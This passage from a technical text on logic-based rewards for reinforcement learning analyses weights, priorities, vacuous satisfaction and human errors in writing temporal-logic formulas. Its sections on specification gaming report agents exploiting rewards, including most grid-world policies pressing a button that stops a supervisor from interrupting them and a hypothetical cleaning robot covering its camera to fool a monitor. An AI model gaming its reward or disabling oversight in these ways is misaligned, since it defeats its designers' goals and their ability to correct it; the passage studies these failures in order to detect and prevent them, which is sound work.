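Another result in the paper makes the 11.73% look less conclusive. In the main comparison, Meng and colleagues included a version of the τ-MDP that took the whole trajectory so far as input and used only the final robustness score as its reward. On the point mass, it succeeded 84.11% of the time, compared with 87.53% for the full method. The comparison favoured the τ-MDP, since each baseline had ten attempts from each starting position and the best one counted, while the new method had one. Even so, robustness alone can train a good policy on a simple system.

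It did much worse on harder systems. The full method succeeded 86.46% of the time on the quadrotor and 61.57% on Ant, where most baselines stayed below 10%. Weighted terms therefore seem to matter most where the robot is hard to control. Success in all of these tests meant satisfying the formula, so the weights affected training but not evaluation.

### A weighted sum of reward machines

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues call their combination of reward machines and STL formulas RM-STL. The formulas detect events, the reward machines pay for them, and the total reward is

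R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

where rᵢ is the reward from machine i and wᵢ is its weight. The designer chooses these weights as well as the rewards inside each machine.

Such numbers can affect what the policy learns. In one task, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. The reward was 1 per step at the start, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. In some training runs, the policy stayed on the left and collected 2 per step until the episode ended.

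Given these rewards, staying on the left can be a reasonable choice. Suppose the cart has many steps remaining and a trip to B either succeeds or ends the episode because the pole falls. Ignoring travel time, the trip is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, because 10 × 0.2 equals the reward of 2 per step for staying. If the reward at B were 3 per step, the threshold would be about 67%. Under the formula "visit A, then B, and keep the pole up", staying on the left always fails, so attempting the trip is better if it has any chance of success.

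Gómez Ruiz and colleagues corrected the behaviour with a logical rule instead of a larger reward. A second machine ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten policies trained with this rule eventually reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some trained without it stayed near 800. The rule is easy to read, but its time limits are new constants that the designer must choose.

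They also trained a simulated car to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. These goals compete, because a fast car may have to leave the right lane to overtake. They write that tuning the rewards and penalties influences which goal has priority. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the car satisfied a formula about returning to it. The weights still determined the trade-off between the goals, and the formulas made it possible to measure.

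### What the formula leaves open

A formula treats all satisfying trajectories as equally good. If the robot has 30 seconds to reach A, arriving after 10 seconds is no better than arriving after 29, and smooth driving is no better than jerky driving. The designer can add a predicate such as "total energy below 50 joules", but this sets a limit rather than a preference for using less energy. A robot that uses 49 joules gains nothing by using fewer, and one that uses 51 fails the whole task.

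The formula also treats all violating trajectories as equally bad, which matters when the requirements can't all hold. Suppose the robot must reach A within 30 seconds and stay out of C, but the way around C takes too long. It can go around and be 0.4 m short of A when time runs out, or cut 0.1 m into C and arrive on time. Both options violate the formula, so both policies have satisfaction probability 0.

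Cutting through has a higher robustness score (−0.1) than going around (−0.4), so the robot enters the forbidden region. If the designer multiplies the margin for C by 10, cutting through scores −1 and the robot goes around. Both margins are already in metres, so matching units doesn't settle the trade-off. The designer has to decide how much lateness to accept to avoid a given amount of intrusion, and leaving the score unchanged sets that trade-off by default.

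### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Ikemoto and Ushio separate the formula from the things it leaves open. Their learner maximises an ordinary return J, which covers fuel use, subject to the condition that a second return J_STL, computed from the formula, is at least l. To handle the condition, they combine the two returns:

J + κ(J_STL − l)

The multiplier κ is a coefficient, but the designer doesn't have to tune it because the algorithm raises it while J_STL is below l and lowers it when J_STL is above l. If a new environment makes it harder to save fuel while satisfying the formula, the algorithm can adjust κ while l stays the same.

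The designer has to choose l instead. Ikemoto and Ushio tested two formulas on a simulated two-wheeled robot. They used l = −40 for the recurrence formula, which required the robot to visit two regions in every window of 100 steps, and l = 35 for the stabilisation formula, which required it to enter one of the regions and stay for 50 steps.

In the recurrence task, the robot loses 1 for each step at which the latest window fails, with a discount factor of 0.99. Some loss is unavoidable because the robot starts outside both regions. If it needs 40 steps to visit both, it loses 33. It could then patrol correctly until step 270, fail every window for the remaining 730 steps, and lose less than 7 more. Its total would be about −39.7, which meets the condition even though the robot violates the formula for most of the episode.

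In the stabilisation task, the threshold is too strict instead. The robot gets nearly 1 for each step at which it has spent the last 50 steps in one region. A single stay of 50 steps satisfies the formula but adds at most 1 towards the required 35. With one permanent stay, the robot reaches 35 only if it completes its first 50 steps in the region by about step 100, although the formula allows the stay to begin as late as step 450.

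These thresholds are hard to justify as translations of the formulas, and Ikemoto and Ushio describe l as a hyperparameter. A threshold on the satisfaction probability, such as "at least 95%", would be much easier to defend than a coefficient, because people can discuss how often a robot may fail without knowing its reward. The difficulty comes from using a discounted count of windows instead of that probability.

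The method also needed a first phase of training without the fuel objective. When this phase was skipped, the robot rarely satisfied the recurrence formula early on, κ grew large, and fuel had almost no effect on learning; in the stabilisation task, J_STL stayed far below the threshold. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore trained on the formula alone for the first 300,000 of the 600,000 steps and then added the fuel objective, which brought J_STL close to the threshold in both tasks.

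J still contained a small weighted sum. It subtracted the squared size of the robot's commands and the robot's distance outside its working area, each with a coefficient of 1. The formula didn't require the robot to stay in its working area, so the robot could leave the area to save fuel.

### Weights inside the formula

Weighted STL, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta proposed after their work on averaged scores, puts the weights into the specification. The designer assigns positive weights to the parts of an "and" or "or", or to different times. One possible rule for "and" gives each part a weight w between 0 and 1. It multiplies the part's margin by w if the part fails and by 1 − w if it holds, then takes the minimum of the results. A part with a large weight then dominates the score both when it fails and when it only just holds.

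In the example with the blocked route, suppose C has weight 0.9 and the deadline has weight 0.1. Going around now scores 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 and cutting through scores 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, so the robot goes around. But going around would score −0.2 if it left the robot 2 m short of A, and the robot would then cut through C. These weights make 1 cm inside C as bad as 9 cm short of A, which is the kind of trade-off that coefficients express.

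Choosing such a weight is no easier than choosing a coefficient in a weighted sum. However, the multipliers are positive, so no weight can turn a violation into a success. Writing the weights in the formula also lets other people see which trade-off the designer made, which can be hard to see if the designer rescales a predicate instead.

### Priorities instead of weights

A designer who never wants to trade safety for punctuality can rank the requirements. A rulebook, a format developed for self-driving cars, consists of rules, a measure of how badly a behaviour violates each one, and an order of importance. In the simplest case, the order is lexicographic, so the more important rule decides between two behaviours and the next rule matters only if they tie. If avoiding C ranks above meeting the deadline, the robot goes around C whether this leaves it 0.4 m or 2 m short of A.

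No weighted sum can reproduce this order for all continuous margins, because a small enough intrusion is penalized less than a large enough delay, whatever the weight on C.

Strict priority causes trouble when there is noise. Suppose a robot that drives to A has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into C, while a robot that never moves has none. The two don't tie on the first rule, so the lexicographic order selects the robot that never moves. Exact ties are rare with continuous measurements, so the lower-ranked rules may hardly ever matter.

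Lexicographic learning methods can avoid this with a tolerance. If the designer treats all policies with less than a 0.1% chance of entering C as equally safe, the method ranks those policies by the deadline, and the robot drives to A. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, the ranking and the measure of violation. For C, the measure could be the probability of entry, the depth of entry or the time spent inside, and these can favour different routes.

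A customer or regulator would understand "avoid C before meeting the deadline" and "accept a 0.1% risk" more easily than a coefficient of 9. Both statements also keep their meaning if the units change from metres to centimetres. Ranking one requirement above another is harder to defend for requirements such as energy and comfort, because most people would accept a slightly rougher ride for a large energy saving.

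Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), by Berducci and colleagues, uses priorities to guide the learner. The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort, and each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds up the results. With one requirement of each kind, the potential is

Φ = s + s·g + s·g·k

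where s is the score for safety, g for the target and k for comfort. If the robot is unsafe and s is 0, the potential is 0 regardless of the other scores. Comfort counts for little while the robot is far from its target.

However, the product doesn't enforce a strict order between target and comfort. A safe robot with a target score of 0.8 and a comfort score of 0 has a potential of 1.8, while a safe robot further from the target, with a target score of 0.5 and a comfort score of 1, has a potential of 2. Like other potential-based shaping, the hierarchy can speed up learning, but it can't resolve a conflict that the underlying reward leaves unresolved.

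HPRS replaces coefficients with a classification of requirements, and it is easy to justify classifying a requirement as comfort. But the designer must also decide which measurements correspond to scores of 0 and 1. For comfort, the designer chooses the acceleration at which the score reaches 0, and halving that limit doubles the effect of each unit of acceleration on the score.

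## Can a policy exploit a logical specification?

Even if the designer chooses every scale and weight sensibly, a learner may earn a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, which reflects the designer's goal.

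A policy can exploit a logical specification in two ways. It can earn a high reward without satisfying the formula, or satisfy the formula without doing what the designer meant. A better translation from formula to reward can prevent the first failure but not the second.

### High reward without satisfaction

Li and colleagues had this failure in mind when they warned that a higher return doesn't necessarily mean that a policy satisfies the task better. Soundness rules out the failure for the exact score of a single, complete trajectory, but not for averages over episodes, sums of scores at each step or badly designed progress bonuses, as earlier examples showed.

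Zhao and Campos describe another way an agent can exploit rewards given at each step. Their reward is based on the margin for the automaton's next transition, which is negative until that transition occurs. The episode ends if the automaton reaches a dead end, so the agent may head for the dead end to avoid further negative rewards. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to reach its goal, and its margin rises evenly from −1 to −0.05 on the way. Its rewards total −10.5. If it instead ends the episode by driving into an obstacle after three steps, they total only about −3. The Hopper described earlier, which may have learned to fall at once, would have had the same incentive.

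Zhao and Campos fix this by limiting each step's reward to between −2 and 2, and by subtracting 2 for every step that remains when the robot enters a dead end. In a 100-step episode, a robot that crashes after three steps then loses another 194. It couldn't lose more by continuing, because no step can lose more than 2. The fix works, but neither the limit nor the penalty comes from the formula.

Smoothing can also score a trajectory that fails the task above one that completes it. As shown earlier, the log-sum-exp score can be positive for a robot that waits just outside its goal. With β = 9 and episodes of 200 steps, the values Li and colleagues used in their vehicle experiments, a robot that spends the whole episode 0.1 outside the goal would score 0.49. A robot that passes through the centre once, with a margin of 0.2, and is 1 outside the goal at every other step would score only 0.20.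 Waiting at the centre scores higher than either, so a perfect learner would still enter the goal, but a learner that had found only the first two behaviours would choose waiting outside.

These failures are fairly easy to detect, because the designer can evaluate the exact formula on test trajectories regardless of the reward used in training. Li and colleagues did this when they compared policies by their unsmoothed scores.

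### Rules that never apply

If the formula itself permits the wrong behaviour, evaluating it on test trajectories doesn't help. The return rule that Bozkurt and colleagues use is an example:

G( target → F[0,30] centre )

A robot that never visits a target satisfies this rule vacuously, and can even get a higher standard robustness score than one that visits a target and returns in time. In the experiments, the targets are at x > 3 and x < −3, and the centre is between −2 and 2. If the robot stays at x = 0, it is always 3 away from the nearest target, so the rule scores 3. If it visits a target and returns in time, the rule scores at most 2, because no point in the centre is more than 2 from its edge. Both scores are positive and both robots satisfy the rule, so the score can be sound and still reward the robot more for avoiding the targets.

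Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by also requiring the robot to visit the two targets in order. This is a liveness clause, which requires something to happen, whereas a safety clause forbids something. A robot that stays at x = 0 now scores −3 for the whole formula. But one visit to each target satisfies the clause, so the robot can then stop. To require regular visits, the designer would have to write something like G F≤200 target.

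Vacuous satisfaction is sometimes what the designer wants, so adding a liveness clause isn't always right. The best way to obey "whenever you spill something, wipe it up" is never to spill anything, and adding "eventually spill something" would be absurd. This rule has the same form as the return rule, so you can't tell from the form alone which of the two the designer wants the robot to trigger.

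### What trained policies did

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured vacuous satisfaction in trained policies. One environment was FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula also contained a rule about two marked squares:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The agent could choose between two routes, each eight moves long. One passed through the "act" square and later the "reset" square, and the other avoided "act". Both satisfied the formula and earned the same task reward.

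Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The paper reports differences between the groups, but the following counts reproduce its averages if each policy always takes the same route:

| Reward | Policies that satisfied the rule vacuously |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task reward | 28 of 49 |
| Reward for satisfying the formula | 44 of 50 |
| Same, with potential-based shaping | 24 of 50 |

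The remaining policy with the task reward didn't satisfy the formula. The result for the second reward shows that vacuous satisfaction can be common, but these policies gained nothing by avoiding the rule. They may have learned to avoid it because such a route is easier to find during exploration, since a route through "act" earns a reward only if the agent also reaches "reset".

In Taxi, another standard grid environment, the agent had to pick up and deliver a passenger, and to visit a location called R whenever a maintenance warning came on. All 15 trained policies avoided triggering the warning. Five of them had learned from the task reward alone, which ignored the formula, so the environment's layout is a better explanation than exploitation of the rule. Either way, these tests don't show what the taxi would do if the warning came on.

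These environments are much simpler than continuous control tasks. The closest case in continuous control is the simulated four-legged robot described earlier, which met its low-speed targets by bouncing rapidly when its formulas didn't prescribe a gait.

### Meeting the letter of a formula

Vacuous satisfaction is only one way to satisfy a formula without doing the task. The following examples are invented, except where they mention a trained policy.

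In the first vehicle task by Li and colleagues, the vehicle had to "eventually" be inside a square and always avoid an obstacle. A vehicle that crosses the square at full speed and drives away satisfies this formula, because it only has to be inside for an instant. If it passes through the centre, it scores higher than a vehicle that parks slightly off-centre. If the vehicle should stay for 5 seconds, the formula has to require it, as in F G≤5 goal.

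Zhao and Campos's specification language has separate commands for getting to a range ("reach") and for getting there and staying as much as possible ("drive"). They translate "drive" as G F(in range), which in a finite episode only requires the robot to be in range at the last step. The rewards at each step, not the formula, give the robot an incentive to stay.

**A sensor reading produced by the wrong means.** Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a scale, and the formula is F(weight > 5 kg). The robot can satisfy it by pressing on the scale with its gripper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions robots that trigger a sensor without completing the task, and advises designers to log real task metrics separately from the reward. The designer could also require the reading to last for 10 seconds with the gripper at least 0.3 m away:

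F G≤10( weight > 5 ∧ d_gripper > 0.3 )

The robot could still put a brick on the scale. A policy may also learn to reach positions where a labeling error makes the formula appear true.

A policy can satisfy a formula throughout an episode yet finish in a state that leads to a violation immediately afterwards. For example, a cart must stay between −6 and 6 m for a 25-second episode. It satisfies the formula even if it ends the episode at 5.9 m, moving outwards at 2 m/s, and would leave the permitted range 0.05 seconds later. If the cart can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop, so the designer could require that much room at the final step. Test episodes that last longer than training episodes would reveal the problem.

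Deadlines that extend past the end of an episode create a similar gap. If the software treats a deadline that hasn't passed yet as met, a robot can visit a target in the last 30 steps and never return. Treating it as missed can fail a robot that had no time to finish.

A policy can satisfy a formula while causing damage the formula doesn't mention. In the running example, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, a robot could knock over a vase between A and B, and its labels would still be ∅, {a}, ∅, {b}, the same as if the vase were standing.

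An explicit clause can help prevent exploitation, as one of Bacchiani's experiments shows. In a grid world called Safe Interruptibility, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. With the ordinary task reward, 47 of 50 policies pressed the button. None of the 100 policies trained with rewards derived from the formula F goal ∧ G ¬button pressed it, and they satisfied the formula half the time, which was the best possible result. Without the clause G ¬button, pressing the button would presumably have been the best policy, because it makes reaching the goal more likely.

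Some loopholes are better fixed in the environment than in the formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from learning environments with too few constraints, where an agent can exploit glitches to bypass the challenge. If a simulated robot can pass through a wall at high speed, the designer should usually repair the simulator. The distinction isn't always clear, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

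### The robot that makes its own mess

Li and colleagues motivated their logical rewards with the example of a robot that learns to clean an office. If the robot gets a reward each time it cleans up a mess, it may learn to make messes to clean up. A logical formula may or may not prevent this, depending on how the designer writes it.

Suppose one piece of trash is on the floor at the start, nobody else drops any, and the robot operates forever. Let "pickup" and "drop" mean that the robot picks up trash or drops it on the floor, and let "mess" mean that the robot's camera detects trash on the floor. This table shows which formulas are true for three behaviours:

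| Formula | Cleans up once | Keeps making and cleaning messes | Covers its camera and never cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| F pickup | true | true | false |
| G F pickup | false | true | false |
| G(mess → F ¬mess) | true | true | true |
| F G ¬mess | true | false | true |
| G(mess → F ¬mess) ∧ G ¬drop | true | false | true |

The formula G F pickup makes the problem worse, because a robot that must keep picking up trash has to keep dropping it. Even F pickup would force the robot to make a mess if the office were clean at the start.

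The third formula describes the state of the floor instead of the act of cleaning. It doesn't forbid making messes, but a reward for satisfying it doesn't increase with the number of messes cleaned, which removes the incentive Li and colleagues describe.

F G ¬mess rules out an endless cycle of making and cleaning messes. In a finite episode, however, it only requires a clean floor at the last step, so the robot can make any number of messes before then. The formula may also be impossible to satisfy if people keep dropping trash. The last formula avoids both problems by forbidding only the robot's own drops, though the robot then needs a reliable way to detect them.

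None of the last three formulas stops the robot from covering its camera. Soundness doesn't help because the robot's measurements still satisfy the formula. The designer could forbid covering the camera or check the floor with a second camera that the robot can't reach.

### Checking whether a clause did any work

Vacuous satisfaction was a problem in model checking before it was one in reinforcement learning. A model checker tests whether every behaviour of a system model satisfies a formula, and typically returns a counterexample if one doesn't. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out that when the formula holds, most tools give no evidence of how the system satisfies it. An error in the formula or the model can then go unnoticed.

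Beer and colleagues developed a method that detects vacuous satisfaction and produces "interesting witnesses", behaviours that satisfy the formula non-vacuously. According to Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, the method was efficient but covered a restricted set of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended vacuity detection to more expressive ones. The basic idea is to make the formula stricter and check whether it still holds.

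To test whether the requirement to return mattered, the designer can replace "centre" in the return rule with a condition that is always false. No return can satisfy this stricter rule, so it is equivalent to G ¬target (never reach the target). If a trajectory satisfies it, the requirement to return played no part in the trajectory's success.

Bacchiani turns this test into a vacuity score for policies, defined as the share of trajectories satisfying the original formula that also satisfy the stricter one. If 90 of 100 test trajectories satisfy the return rule and 72 of those never visit a target, the score is 72/90, or 0.8. The score is undefined if no trajectory satisfies the original formula.

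A high vacuity score doesn't show whether the policy had an alternative, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any policy with a high enough satisfaction probability can achieve. In FrozenLake it was 0, so the vacuous policies could have taken the other route without losing anything. This calculation was exact because the environment was small. In continuous control, a designer can still estimate a policy's vacuity score from sampled trajectories, but would have to approximate the lowest possible score.

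Some problems can be detected before training. If the specification also contains the clause G ¬target, no run that satisfies the specification can trigger the return rule. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers such checks for formulas written before any system exists.

Vacuity checks can also flag harmless cases, such as a robot that never spills anything. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some results highly informative and others meaningless. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which results matter.

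A designer might instead remove a clause, retrain the policy and see whether its behaviour changes, but Bacchiani proves that this test can be misleading. If some policy is certain to satisfy the full formula, it is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. The two trained policies may then differ only because each learner happened to find a different one of several equally good policies.

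For a valid comparison, Bacchiani used one formula that required visiting the "act" square and another that forbade it. All 50 policies trained on each formula learned to satisfy it, so the formulas did influence behaviour. Such comparisons need care, because in an audit of 173 published specifications, only 631 of 4,526 formula parts passed the basic checks for a test based on weakening them.

### Forcing, searching and monitoring

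If a policy avoids a rule's trigger, the designer can force the trigger in tests. For the return rule, some test episodes can start with the robot at a target. This shows whether the robot can return, without adding a clause that makes it seek out targets. Forcing the trigger is better than adding such a clause when the robot shouldn't cause the event, as with fire alarms or spills. Bacchiani recommends these tests before deployment and, when two policies are otherwise equally good, prefers the one that exercises the rule.

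Falsification searches for starting positions and disturbances that make the policy violate the formula. The search can move towards conditions with lower robustness scores, which can help find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If the policy fails from one starting position in 10,000, 100 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including a failure.

Ordinary falsification doesn't find behaviour that satisfies a faulty formula. For that, the designer needs a second criterion that doesn't depend on the formula's own measurements. In the toaster task, this could be a camera that checks whether the bread is in the slot. The designer can then search for trajectories that satisfy

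φ ∧ ¬(bread in slot)

where φ is the original specification. The designer could even train a policy on this formula before training the real one. If it succeeds, the specification has a loophole.

A runtime monitor evaluates the formula while the robot works. It can raise an alarm if the robot enters C, or if 30 steps pass after a visit to a target without a return. It can also count how often each rule applies. If the robot has worked for a month without visiting a target, the count for the return rule will be zero, which reveals a problem that a list of violations would not show. But a monitor that relies on the cleaning robot's covered camera would also miss the mess.

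### Repairing one clause at a time

A faulty formula has an advantage over a faulty sum of rewards: the designer can often find the clause responsible and test a new version on recorded trajectories without retraining. In their second vehicle task, Li and colleagues used the same "don't revisit" clause as in the arm experiment, G(goal → X G ¬goal). As explained earlier, it forbids the robot from staying in a goal for two consecutive steps. A designer who notices this can rewrite the clause so that it applies only when the robot leaves:

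G( (goal ∧ X ¬goal) → X G ¬goal )

A trajectory that stays in the goal for five steps and then leaves for good violates the old clause but satisfies the new one. A trajectory that returns after leaving violates both. The clauses about order and obstacles are unchanged.

Designers can repair hand-written rewards too. If the cleaning robot gets +1 for each pickup, a penalty of 2 for each drop makes every cycle of dropping and cleaning a net loss. But when the reward has more terms, the penalty trades off against all of them. For example, if the robot might drop trash while carrying it to the bin, it may learn to leave the trash where it is.

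Adding a clause with "and" is more predictable, because every trajectory that violated the old formula also violates the new one. The addition can't reopen a loophole the old formula had closed, but it can make the task impossible, and the next policy may find a different loophole. Replacing a clause, as in the goals example, doesn't have the same guarantee, so the designer should check the new formula against the bad trajectories the old one rejected.

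## Do people write and check formulas correctly?

Proponents of temporal logic often say that faulty clauses are easier to notice because people can read the formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

### Checking a formula against a goal

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw a grid map of a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some satisfying plan could lose,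 or no plan could satisfy the specification.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and then stopped. A designer who checks formulas this way will miss loopholes, because a loophole is a plan that satisfies the formula but that nobody thought of.

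Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored a little higher (the correlation was 0.28), but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Some cases showed the specification as indented English text or a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats, so the notation can't be the whole problem.

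The game was new to everyone, and even experts rarely check specifications by hand, so the 45% doesn't predict how well an engineer would check them for a familiar robot.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up with 55 participants to test whether drawing trajectories helps people judge if a specification is valid. Before answering "valid", two of the three groups had to draw three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software also checked that the drawings satisfied the specification. This group got 67% right, the group that drew without this check 66%, and the group that drew nothing 62%.

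There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have scored 50%. The differences between the groups weren't significant, but the analysis included only about 15 people per group. A true benefit of 10 percentage points would be compatible with these results.

### Writing a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied LTL in four rounds, the first of which served to find good questions. The later rounds tested 57 students on a university logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students from a later year of the course. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the first row calculated from the errors they list:

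| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a formula is true of a given sequence | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate an English sentence into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was the hardest task for every group, and it is the one designers have to do. But Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many misconceptions in the first round, so the error rate for ordinary requirements may be lower.

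The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (G). Without its outer G, the doorbell rule G(bell → F door) becomes bell → F door, which applies only to the first step. If the bell doesn't ring at that step, the robot can ignore every later ring. "Once the alarm has sounded, the arm must stay still" also needs an inner G, as in G(alarm → G still), because G(alarm → still) lets the arm move again as soon as the alarm stops.

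Students also had trouble with "until". Several wrote G red U ¬red, which Greenman and colleagues call unsatisfiable. By the usual definition, though, the formula is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because that satisfies the "until" immediately.

The same research group later built an online tutor, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The missing "always" was again the most common misconception. This error rate isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the tutor's questions are multiple-choice and adapt to each user's weaknesses.

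In their slides on the tutor, Prasad and colleagues use the sentence "The blue light turns on exactly once". A tempting translation is

F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue)

but this only says that there is a last step at which the light is on. The light could have gone on and off ten times before. A correct version is ¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which keeps the light off until its only appearance. For a robot that must dispense one dose of medicine, the first formula would permit an overdose.

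### A wrong sign in print

Experts also make small mistakes. Bozkurt and colleagues place the centre between −2 and 2, but the inequalities they print for it, x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0, cannot both be true. They should be 2 − x ≥ 0 and x + 2 ≥ 0. The same signs as the printed ones are correct for the two targets, x − 3 ≥ 0 and −(x + 3) ≥ 0, because the targets lie outside a band and the formula joins them with "or".

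The error in the printed predicates is almost certainly a misprint that didn't affect the experiment. With those predicates, the robot could never return to the centre, so every visit to a target would violate the return rule and no policy could satisfy the full task. But the paper reports satisfaction rates at or near 1. It also gives 1.5 as the highest possible robustness score, which fits the intended task because at x = 4.5 the robot is 1.5 inside the first target and 1.5 from the safety limit at 6. A program that tests whether a formula can be satisfied would have detected the error.

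### Hand-designed rewards

Rewards are easy to get wrong too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had earlier found the same practice in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

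Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function here has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy didn't do the task.

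The experts typically treated the reward as a grade for each situation, whereas the learner adds rewards up over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranks the situations sensibly, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. If the food and water are in opposite corners, an agent that walks between them averages about 0.6 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages more than 0.7, so the best policy is never to eat.

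The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to their learning algorithm or its settings. In a separate experiment, rankings of thousands of rewards were largely uncorrelated between settings. Whether a trajectory satisfies a formula doesn't depend on the algorithm, which is an advantage for evaluation. But designers can overfit the shaping terms and scales they add to a formula just as easily.

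### Why the figures can't settle the question

| Study | Participants | Task | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 62, mostly without training in logic | Judge whether a specification guarantees a win | 55% of answers |
| Hurley and colleagues | 55, mostly from the general public | The same, with two possible answers | 35% of answers |
| Greenman and colleagues | 29 researchers | Write a formula for one sentence | 28% of answers |
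| Booth and colleagues | 30 experts in reinforcement learning | Design a reward and train an agent | 53% of people |

The 28% for formulas and the 53% for rewards aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of answers and the second a share of people. A researcher who gets 28% of single sentences wrong would get 63% of specifications with three such clauses wrong, if the errors are independent. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study also had a harder job, since their reward had to make the agent learn quickly as well as describe the task, while the researchers weren't asked for a formula that a robot could learn from.

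A fair experiment would randomly assign experts to write either a formula or a reward for the same task, then test both against the experts' own judgement of sample trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric of this kind, which compares a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's preferences, but warns that it can mislead if people misstate their preferences. None of the four studies compared formulas and rewards this way, so they don't show whether formulas are easier to get right than coefficients.

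### Patterns and translation by language models

With specification patterns, designers don't have to combine operators by hand, which should prevent errors such as a missing "always". But Menghi and colleagues measured how many existing specifications their patterns cover, not whether designers pick the right pattern.

Language models can draft a formula from an ordinary sentence. Researchers often measure their accuracy by comparing the output with a reference formula, either symbol by symbol or by testing logical equivalence. Equivalence is the fairer test, because formulas that are written differently, such as F(a ∧ F b) and F(F b ∧ a), can mean the same thing. But both methods work only if the reference expresses what the user meant.

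Greenman and colleagues found that people can interpret even very short sentences differently. The researchers intended "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which is also true if the light is on from the start. Some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later, ¬blue ∧ F blue. In the round with 57 students, 18 answers were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. A translator could match every reference formula and still give these students the wrong one.

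One possible safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it, but Siu and colleagues found that people who read the specification in English judged it no more accurately. Automatic translations can also be obscure. Prasad and colleagues concede that their tutor translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". A language model would write more fluently, but fluent text can hide the difference between two readings.

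Training a robot on the generated formula tests more directly whether the formula matches what people intended, because they can watch the robot's behavior. Researchers noticed an unwanted bounce this way in the four-legged robot trained on GPT-5.5's formulas.

### Formulas mined from demonstrations

Specification mining infers a formula, or the constants in one, from recorded behaviour. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose formulas, then finds parameter values for which expert trajectories satisfy them.

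Suppose three expert trajectories come within 0.62, 0.70 and 0.81 m of the centre of region C. The template "always d_C > c" fits all three for any c below 0.62. If the software chooses the strictest value that fits, it will forbid paths that the designer's threshold of 0.5 m would allow. If it chooses a looser value, the designer can't tell from the data whether that value is safe, because the experts never came too close. Mining can also pick up habits, since "always pass on the left" fits the data if all three experts happened to pass C on that side.

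In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) mine STL formulas from simulated driving data and use them to predict from sensor readings when a safety property will be violated. They report better accuracy than existing methods, but they measure accuracy against a safety property that was already chosen, so their result doesn't show whether that property was the right one.

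### Asking about example trajectories

In Greenman and colleagues' study, people judged single sequences far more reliably than they wrote formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this kind of judgement. The user labels sequences as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in plain language, and the software discards every candidate formula that contradicts a label.

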